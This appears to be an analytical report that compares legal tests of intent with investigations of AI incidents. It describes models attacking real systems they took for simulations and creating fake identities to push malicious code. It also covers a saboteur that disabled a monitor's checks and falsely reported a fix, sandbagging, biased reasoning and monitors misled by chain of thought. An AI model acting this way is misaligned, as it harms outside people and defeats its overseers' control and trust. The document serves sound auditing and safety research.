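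Six weeks later, Anthropic changed its mind. It had found a fourth incident by then, and it now blamed two forms of misalignment: recklessness and *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

A court would not have accepted an employer's word about its own sincerity without letting the other side test it. Anthropic had also given an earlier reason for doubt in the system card for Mythos 5, a safety report on the model. It wrote that the model sometimes took reckless actions for a user, and that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive.

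The model's reasoning could also mislead automated investigators. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model, over the full transcript of the incident, and the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. It flagged about 50% when the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the messages, commands and results.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. Researchers took each tool output (the text a model gets back after running a command) from the incident and showed it on its own to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three places, or about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not say whether the output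 was real.

In one of the three places, the model noticed that a registration page had bot protection and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real site would be an attack on the real world and not okay. It then concluded, fairly confidently, that the internet was simulated, and continued.

This comparison makes lack of ability an unlikely explanation. It is weaker evidence of bias than the gap between 79% and 1% suggests, because the fresh copies had not read the prompt, which wrongly told the model that it had no internet access. A model that trusted the prompt had good reason to think initially that a real connection was unlikely. Suppose it put the chance at 1%, and each realistic output was four times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After one such output, the chance would still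 be only about 4%, so it would be reasonable to call the output simulated. After five independent outputs, the chance would be about 91%.

Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions and saw many more than five such signs. The signs were not fully independent, since a sufficiently elaborate replica of the internet would explain them all. But the model never systematically tested whether it was in such a replica. When security companies' scanners installed its package, the model assumed the scanners were scripted actors. An evaluator could make the comparison fairer by giving the fresh copies the original prompt but not the model's plan.

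The change in the model's answers over time is harder to explain as a mistake. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400. Evidence that the systems were real had accumulated throughout, so a model following that evidence should have acknowledged the possibility more often.

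The doubts partly returned later. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the older part of a transcript with a summary, a process called *compaction*. After the second compaction, the model acknowledged possible real effects in about 40% of answers, and then in about 30%. This suggests that its certainty depended on the accumulated text and was not a settled belief.

A model can acknowledge that its actions might cause harm and still think harm unlikely. Mythos 5 often conceded a small chance of harm, such as 10%, and the researchers then asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it declared instead that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2%, although nothing about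 the target had changed.

The audience mattered as well. When the researchers described their question as a private note that no operator would read, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27%. The model may have been holding back its doubts from humans, or the words "private note" may have prompted it to look for doubts. Either way, an investigator can't treat any single answer as the model's belief.

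### When doubt did not stop the attack

The honest-belief rule assumes that the belief explains the act. Anthropic tested this by adding realistic or fake-looking details to what Mythos 5 had just seen, then resampling from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. The realistic details raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs with either kind of detail. In one run it wrote that the site looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

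If the model had attacked only because it thought the target was fake, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. But the model may have taken "might be real" to mean a small probability, too small to change its decision. In that case its belief was sincere, but its attacks could still fairly be called reckless, because it accepted a real chance of harming strangers when stopping would only have meant failing a test.

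The researchers then added one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. After that, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. This is evidence against the model wanting to harm real people. But the line was unlike anything a computer normally prints, so the model may have taken it for a warning from whoever was running the test.

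Reminding the model of its instructions worked only briefly. The researchers inserted a user message limiting the scope to the systems named in the task, then varied how many turns the model took between that message and the next harmful step.

| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. This pattern complicates the question of what the model knew. A court would normally say that an employee who had read a rule a few minutes earlier knew it, but three turns after the reminder, the rule had less than half its original effect on Mythos 5, even though it was still in the model's context.

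Momentum also affects the experiments. A rerun that begins halfway through an attack can overstate how willing the model would have been to start it, because the model sees a long record of its own harmful actions and may continue the pattern. In longer reruns, the researchers also had a Claude model invent the tool outputs. They had language models grade the results, since there were too many for people to check every one. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually err in the same direction in both.

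### Signs of doubt inside the model

Anthropic also looked for beliefs that Mythos 5 did not write down. It used its natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal activations into a paragraph of plain English. Researchers applied it to 234 actions in which the model explicitly called its environment simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the paragraph indicated that the situation was real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt that it was simulated.

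A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. It linked activations to words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

Both results point towards unspoken doubt, but neither is strong evidence. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions. An evaluator interpreting the 19% would want to know how often it describes a situation as real when the model is in a simulation. It also described 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions as rationalisations, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that these phrases may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. It regards the interpretability results as inconclusive on their own.

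It gives the most weight to the chain of thought and the follow-up answers, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The reruns probably deserve more weight as evidence of what the model believed, because they do not depend on the model's reports of its own reasons. Relying on such reports led to the mistaken account in July.

### Opus 4.7 and the internal research model

The other incidents involved different beliefs. Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application. After failing for most of the session, it found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that company instead, downloading users' data and deleting an account.

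Opus 4.7 wrote plainly that the site was real. When Anthropic asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission. Its most common guess was that the organisers had an arrangement with the company. The researchers tested this by changing one thing at a time:

- Adding a registration record for a business several years old made the company look more real. The rate of action against it barely moved, from about 69% to 67%.
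- Adding a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted lowered the rate to about 23%, nearly all of it reading without changing anything.
- Adding a note from the operator that prohibited access lowered it to zero.

The model's behaviour therefore depended on whether it thought it had permission. Its belief looks sincere, but the model had done almost nothing to check it. It raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not allowed. An employer with a belief like this might win under the Seventh Circuit's rule in *Kariotis* but would probably lose under the Sixth Circuit's, because a shared name and a working connection are very weak evidence that a company has agreed to an attack.

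After its practice target shut down partway through a task, an unreleased Anthropic research model found a route to the internet and spent about 50,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) trying to work out whether what it saw was real. It decided that it was in a sealed replica of the entire internet. It had classed 31% of the evidence from this period as real, while a fresh copy of the model classed 66% of the same evidence as real. The model then broke into another organisation's system. It later recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

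That was partly luck, although it looks like good faith. In reruns from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It backed off every time when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. Its actions depended on its belief much more clearly than Mythos 5's did, and the fault lay in how it reached that belief.

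The model would also have preferred to stop. When the researchers reran the incident with an added instruction that let it end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the fourth incident, had tried to abort its task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software blocked the command. A model that repeatedly tries to quit is unlikely to have been looking for an excuse to attack.

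### The UK incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July, but this one involved deception of real people. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

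Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people have lumped together incidents with different causes. Anthropic's tests were connected to the internet by accident, while AISI had deliberately allowed access. This difference also affects what a model could reasonably believe, because Anthropic's prompts had falsely ruled out a real internet connection.

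AISI was more cautious in August than Anthropic had been in July, writing that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. In some runs, AISI had also mistakenly ruled out the intended solution in its instructions, which made the task nearly impossible. But this did not fully explain the behaviour, because the model acted the same way in other runs where it had the instructions it needed.

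The fake identities do not by themselves show that Mythos 5 knew the maintainer was real. People seldom disguise themselves from someone they think is imaginary, but deceiving a simulated employee can be a legitimate move in a hacking exercise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested what the model knew by replaying the incident without internet access. They took the summary that compaction would have produced just before Mythos 5 submitted its code. They removed words such as "persona", which wrongly implied that the maintainer was simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue in some runs and asked it about the situation in others.

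With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run, though not every run ended in a harmful act, because the researchers counted preparing one as continuing. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 runs. An explicit prohibition therefore worked most of the time, as the outright statement had in Anthropic's experiment, but giving the model facts and leaving it to draw its own conclusion did not.

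This is the strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had the knowledge it needed, but it is less clear that the model used it. Asking a model about harm prompts it to consider harm, which it may never do while working on a task. Across the models that attacked, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model that considered the harm and went ahead can fairly be called reckless. If it never considered the harm, its answers show only that it could have worked it out, which is closer to negligence.

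The wording of the question matters here too. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

### Bad arguments that all point the same way

Järviniemi and colleagues also studied how Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file in the maintainer's project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the person it was attacking must be part of it. This follows only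 if attacking the person was the intended solution. The model also occasionally cited messages it had posted itself.

The researchers infer from this a form of *motivated reasoning*, in which wanting a conclusion influences how the model weighs the evidence. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They also note that Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them well.

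The comparison with less capable models is more convincing than the one-sidedness of the bad arguments. The maintainer was a real person, so arguments for that conclusion were more likely to be sound, and most bad arguments would conclude that the maintainer was simulated even if the model had no stake in the answer. A fairer test would include cases where the person is simulated and the model can finish its task only by treating the person as real. If the model then made bad arguments that the person was real, the task would clearly be shaping its conclusions.

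The error could also have a less suspicious source. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. That assumption was usually right in training, but in the real world it would produce false beliefs without any motive. It would not explain why Mythos 5 became less willing to acknowledge real effects after it had committed to a plan.

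### Why newer models attacked less

Anthropic published its own study of the UK incident on the same day as AISI. It called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", according to Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. The rate was 13% when Anthropic rewrote part of the model's earlier reasoning to include a worry about harming real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers.

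Two differences between the experiments may explain why Anthropic saw a drop to 13% while AISI found that clarifications changed nothing. AISI made its edits when the model was about to submit its code, by which point the model may have been likely to submit it regardless. AISI also supplied facts for the model to interpret, while Anthropic wrote the worry about harm into the model's own reasoning. Similarly, the research model backed off reliably only when its reasoning began with the right conclusion. Both models seem more likely to act on a conclusion already in their reasoning than to reach it from the evidence.

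Newer Anthropic models began the attack in 0% to 13% of the replays. AISI found a similar improvement in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios. There, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5.

Anthropic and AISI explain this differently, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, much less often than the newer Anthropic models.

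Anthropic went back to a midpoint in Mythos 5's training and trained a second version on more tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish. This experiment provides evidence that a comparison between generations can't. The second version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left some early tasks of this kind out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

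Since the two versions share the first part of their training, the extra tasks probably caused much of the difference. But the scores come from simulated scenarios, and the extra training might also have made the model better at recognising tests. Anthropic could check this by measuring how often each version recognises a test. If both recognise tests equally often and the second version still reasons with less bias, better alignment becomes the more likely explanation.

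Models' stated reasons for stopping are also informative. In AISI's scenarios, the newer Anthropic models mostly wrote that the attack was harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to obtain an account. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but that is less reassuring if it stopped mainly because the attack was difficult.

### Outside investigators

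Anthropic developed the model and AISI designed the test, so each was investigating failures in which it had a part. Both have agreed to give access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the Anthropic incidents yet.

METR has reported on another incident from that July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. This finding doesn't establish whether the agents believed the break-in was allowed, so a developer would have to investigate that separately.

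### Whether an honest belief can excuse a model

The honest-belief rule works because the belief gives the employer a reason unrelated to the forbidden motive. If that motive helped produce the belief, this justification weakens. In a related case, *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a hospital fired an army reservist partly because of an accusation from a supervisor who resented his military duties. The final decision-maker did not share that resentment, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that the hospital could still be liable.

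A model's drive to finish its task can play a role like the supervisor's in *Staub*. If that drive leads the model to conclude that its victims are fake, the conclusion is not an independent reason for the attack, even if the model sincerely believes it. The comparison is limited because the supervisor in *Staub* had to intend the harm to the reservist, and a drive to finish a task involves no such intention. The biased belief is therefore a poor excuse, but it is not evidence of a harmful goal.

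A false belief explains much of what Opus 4.7 and the research model did. Both changed their behaviour when the researchers corrected the belief, so their attacks were largely mistakes, though careless ones. Mythos 5 has less of an excuse, because it acknowledged possible harm around the time it chose its plan, and stronger signs that the situation was real changed what it wrote much more than what it did. Its behaviour in Anthropic's incident is best described as reckless.

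Wilful blindness fits less well. Mythos 5 failed to check whether its targets were real, but nobody has shown that it deliberately avoided finding out or that it thought they were probably real. It gave low probabilities that they were real, but these are poor evidence because they fell further under questioning.

Correcting a model's belief protects people only if the model acts on the correction. A single reminder to Mythos 5 of which systems were in scope lost most of its effect within three turns, so a developer would have to keep repeating the reminder or block actions outside those systems.

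## Models built to have a known goal

The judge in *Hicks* decided that the evidence did not prove a racial motive, and nobody could check whether he was right. A verdict does not reveal what the employer was thinking, so courts never learn how often their rules of inference give the wrong answer. People who investigate AI incidents have the same problem. The separate experiments in *Model Incrimination* can support one another, but the researchers had no known answer to check them against.

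Researchers can avoid this problem by building a *model organism*, a model they train to have a known flaw or goal. They give the model to investigators who have not been told what the flaw or goal is, and count how often the investigators find it.

### From one hidden goal to fifty-six models

Marks and colleagues ran an early auditing game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human investigators found the hidden goal. But four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people who have learned the answer cannot play again.

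AI agents can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the same hidden goal 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. The success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings.

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the game to 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations on AI safety. For each behaviour they trained four versions of a model, two on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess. An automated system pressed the models for admissions, and the researchers rewrote the answers that revealed the behaviour and trained the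 models on the rewritten answers. For half of the models, the training also penalised the original confessions, which made those models harder to question.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, which could chat with the target and use one extra tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the investigation as a success if any guess described the implanted behaviour.

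| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote many unfinished texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that set up many user messages for the target to write | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplied the opening words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated safety test | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

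Without the helper model, the three best tools scored no better than chat, partly because the investigator used them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the investigator never tried it.

Steering means adding a pattern to a model's activations, here one associated with honest answers. It made the results worse because the steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the investigator followed up on these false confessions. An admission is therefore not more reliable just because it was obtained by changing the model's activations.

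Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. Text continuation with a helper found the behaviour in over 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A model that acquired a goal in ordinary training might resemble either group or neither.

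The benchmark only partly tests whether an investigator can tell if a harmful output reflects a goal or a mistake. Every target has an implanted behaviour and wrong guesses are not penalised, so the score does not show how often an investigator would report such a behaviour in a model that has none. The investigator also needs only to describe the behaviour, not explain it. If it reports that a model invents citations, it succeeds whether or not the model knows they are false.

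### Models that rate themselves

Sheshadri and colleagues had to train their models not to confess because many readily confessed when asked. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) studied models without such training. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 samples of insecure code. Such narrow training can also make a model harmful on unrelated topics, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Vaugrante and colleagues then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code.

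To measure harm, the researchers gave each model 320 provocative prompts, ten times each, and kept the most harmful of the ten answers to each prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.07 at the start, 0.71 after training on wrong trivia answers, and 0.43 after retraining. The researchers also asked the models to rate themselves, sometimes indirectly, by asking them to answer an unrelated question in one language if they were harmless and in another if they were harmful. The trivia models' self-rated harmfulness averaged 0.62 after that training and 0.14 after retraining. Across 15 model versions, measured and self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

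The harmful training may have given the models a villainous character that includes a description of itself, which would let them call themselves evil without introspecting on what they have done. The retrained models give this explanation some support. Measured harm fell to 0.18 in the full-size trivia model, but the two smaller ones stayed much more harmful even though their self-ratings had dropped. If the models were judging themselves by their behaviour, harm and self-ratings should have fallen together, although imprecise introspection could also produce such a gap.

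Researchers could test this by showing another model the same training examples and asking it to predict how harmful the trained model would be. If the other model's predictions were as accurate as the self-ratings, there would be no reason to think the trained model has special access to its own behaviour.

A developer who relied on self-ratings would have cleared the smaller models too early. These models also had no reason to hide anything, unlike a model with a goal that its developer would train away. And a self-rating describes the model in general, not the cause of a particular action. A manager who admits he is prejudiced is more likely to have discriminated, but he may have rejected a particular applicant for another reason. Likewise, a model that calls itself harmful may still have deleted a monitor by mistake.

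Training can make self-reports more specific. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) implanted known behaviours in hundreds of models and trained one small add-on that makes each model describe its implanted behaviour. On AuditBench, investigators with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best tool in the comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, so the advantage may be only about one percentage point.

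Shenoy and colleagues also applied the add-on to a replica of the 2025 model with the hidden goal. Its output then disclosed 16 of the 52 behaviours that served the goal, up from two, but never the goal. An investigator would still have had to infer the goal from the behaviours, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed is impossible without further assumptions.

Two other models came from a sandbagging game in which ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the add-on, they reported something like sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for comparable models that do not sandbag. Such an answer is about twice as likely from a sandbagger, so a single one would raise the estimated probability that a model is sandbagging from 5% to about 10%.

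### Innocent models in the line-up

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) mixed three saboteurs with two benign models, because an auditor who knows that every model is a saboteur never has to recognize a benign one. They trained the saboteurs to damage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. A human auditor, who did not know which models were saboteurs, had two hours to study the output of an automated auditor.

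One saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It disabled the checks for deception and self-preservation, then reported that it had fixed the service. On its own, this could be a clumsy repair. Another saboteur's intent was clearer because it wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. The benign models still aroused some suspicion because one of them had given a plainly false report while acting as a monitor.

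Working alone, the automated auditor caught only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations. Statistics across many decisions can strengthen a weak case, but here averaging over thousands of conversations hid strong evidence, because all five models behaved badly in many of them.

The saboteurs did not try to hide what they were doing, so the audit might still miss one that does. The audit also tested for only one kind of fault. Anthropic has since written that its pre-release audits did not warn of misalignment as severe as that in the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, where the models were reckless and nobody had planted a goal.

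*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of five misaligned models with a control trained on the same user prompts but with well-behaved answers. The flaws include stopping a long task early and failing to point out a danger to the user. Controls like these let researchers count how often investigators wrongly accuse a well-behaved model. But the controls never act harmfully, so an investigator only has to check whether a model does. In a real incident, the model has already acted harmfully, and investigators have to determine why.

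### Two models, one harmful act

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a test of whether an investigator can tell deliberate harm from a mistake. Researchers would build two models that take the same harmful action, one knowingly and the other by mistake. The investigator would write a report on each, and a third party, such as another language model, would read the reports. The investigator passes only if the reports incriminate the first model and clear the second.

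The researchers have tried a version they call "hacky", but they report no results. It uses a task from SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which a model has an ordinary job and a harmful side job. Here the ordinary job is to pay back a friend, and the side job is to send money to an address that differs from the friend's by one letter. The knowing model gets both instructions. For the mistaken model, the researchers had a model do only the ordinary job, then edited its transcript to replace the right address with the wrong one everywhere. Both transcripts therefore show a payment to the wrong address.

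The trial shows how hard it is to build a fair pair. An investigator could catch the knowing model by comparing the address it paid with the friend's real address, which should still be in its files. The other model's files contain only the wrong address, so it used bad information correctly and did not misread anything. The two models would be harder to tell apart if both had the right address and one copied it wrongly. The knowing model is also following its prompt, which the investigator must not see, and it may be treating the task as a game.

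A version with many pairs would measure how often investigators wrongly incriminate a mistaken model, which is the number evaluators most lack. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators incriminate 80% of the knowing models and 20% of the mistaken ones. An incriminating report then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability that a model is knowing from 5% to about 17%. Investigators who incriminated every knowing model but also half of the mistaken ones would score higher on a benchmark that counts only successful detections. However, their incriminating reports would have a likelihood ratio of only 2 and would raise the same 5% probability to less than 10%.

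Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's saboteur and loyal agent, the models in this test need to act alike in only one situation, so an investigator can look for other situations in which they act differently, or examine their internals.

### Whether planted goals resemble natural ones

Scores on model organisms are useful only if finding a planted goal is about as hard as finding one that a model acquired in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found reason to doubt that the two are similarly hard. They compared each fine-tuned model's activations with those of the original model on the first few words of random web pages unrelated to the fine-tuning. The average difference still indicated the topic of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, it translated into words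 such as "culinary".

An AI investigator with this information identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for the best investigator that could only chat with the models. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, left few or no traces. Minder and colleagues suspect the planted models have overfitted to a narrow set of examples. An investigator that does well on such models may be detecting the narrow training, and might do much worse on a goal that arose naturally.

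They recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data, which removed most of the traces in their tests. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found this remedy unreliable. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and tried to match how strongly the models showed each quirk. In eight comparisons using one detection tool, mixing made the quirk harder to find in two, easier to find in two, and made little difference in four. The tool's average success fell more sharply, from 41.1% to 16.3%, when a fresh model learned the quirk only by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. Nobody knows which of these methods is closest to how a real goal would arise.

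In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained medical models to change their answer when the patient had a certain trait, for instance to choose a lower dose for Asian patients, which is close to disparate treatment. They trained only the final answer, not the reasoning that the models wrote. An AI auditor recovered the racial bias best and the age bias worst. Without internal tools, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model mentioned the bias in its reasoning. That is discouraging for cases like the résumé experiments, where the models never mentioned race or sex.

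Fine-tuning can also damage a model's general abilities, which can make its goal harder or easier to detect. Models with the racial bias revealed more about it if they had kept more of their medical ability, while models with a gender bias revealed less if they had kept more of their chat ability. Results on model organisms could therefore overstate or understate how easy natural goals are to detect.

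### Whether the answer key is right

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack such examples. Calling an output deceptive assumes that the system was trying to make someone believe something false, and researchers cannot tell that from the output alone.

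Smith and colleagues illustrate the range of deception with animals and people. A stick insect fools predators by its shape. A dog may whine at the door to get into the garden because whining has worked before, without any idea of its owner's beliefs. A poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think. Smith and colleagues want to detect deception like the poker player's, but many test cases may be closer to the dog's.

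Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which a model summarised loan applications. The model earned rewards for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. In a discrimination lawsuit, the same behaviour by an employer would look like a pretext for discrimination. But the model may have learned only a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities, without any awareness that this misled the monitor. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a reflex but say that only further investigation could establish this.

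After planting a goal in a model, researchers still have to check what the model believes, because ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does but not necessarily what it believes. Training on documents that describe a false fact only sometimes makes a model believe it. If researchers then train the model to hide the belief, they lose the easiest way to check whether the model holds it.

These models may also be role-playing the goals they were built to have. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark, it wrote stage directions about its own posture, as if it were writing fiction. The AuditBench models all play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, so a model built to be secretly loyal to Russia may have that loyalty or may only be playing a character who does.

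Smith and colleagues see some promise in studying agents, whose actions can contradict their words. They warn that these cases also have many possible explanations. In the two-model test, researchers could label a model as knowing the disputed fact only if its other actions depended on that fact. A model that sends a payment to the wrong address only when nobody will check it has probably noticed that the address is wrong.

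### What looking inside a model adds

Model organisms also give some idea of how much an investigator gains from a model's activations, a kind of evidence that no court has.

Comparing a model with an earlier version has produced the best results, including the 91% success rate. This suits a developer who wants to know what one round of training changed. But Szablewski and colleagues found that their tools generally did worse without an earlier version, and they note that many leading models have no natural version to compare against. The comparison also reveals what the training was about, which doesn't establish the motive for a particular act.

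On AuditBench, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing. Smith and colleagues add that a probe can detect deception only if something recurs inside the model whenever it deceives. They expect simple reflexes to work by separate mechanisms, so a probe trained on reflexes might miss a planned deception.

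Anthropic's tools hinted at unspoken doubt in Mythos 5, but nobody knows what that model believed, so nobody can score them on that case.

Tools that examine a model's internals may be most useful as a source of leads. One AuditBench model was sceptical of AI regulation but showed it only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With a tool that breaks activations into recognisable features, it found features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, which led it to ask about AI policy. It discovered the bias in 8 of 16 runs and could confirm it from the model's own answers without relying on the tool. Two tools that only exchanged text with the model did better still, at 15 of 16.

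## How much proof is needed, and who must supply it

An investigation usually ends with a probability that the model had a harmful goal, and someone must then decide whether it is high enough to act on. American courts require different levels of proof for different decisions. In most civil cases, including job discrimination suits, the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

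Justice Harlan explained the difference in *In re Winship* (1970) by comparing the harm done by each kind of error. Convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. In a civil suit, wrongly ruling for the plaintiff is generally no worse than wrongly ruling for the defendant. If both errors are equally harmful, a court does the least harm on average by ruling for whichever side is more likely to be right.

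### Who holds the evidence

In the three-step test for employment cases, the employer has to give its reason for rejecting the plaintiff once the plaintiff has a prima facie case. Under *Burdine*, an employer that stays silent loses if the court believes the plaintiff's evidence, and a reason has to be specific enough for the plaintiff to try to disprove it. The employer knows why it rejected someone and keeps the records, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted in a footnote to *Teamsters* that presumptions often reflect one side's better access to the proof.

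An investigator can ask the model why it produced the harmful output, but the model may be unable to identify the cause. The developer has the transcripts, the training data and the means to replay the event, so it should have to provide them.

An employer that withholds its reason is hiding evidence about its own motive, whereas a developer that withholds transcripts may be hiding weak security, which reveals little about the model's goals. An evaluator who cannot get the transcripts therefore has no reason to raise the estimated probability of a harmful goal, but should keep any restrictions in place. Otherwise a developer could get restrictions lifted by withholding evidence that might support them.

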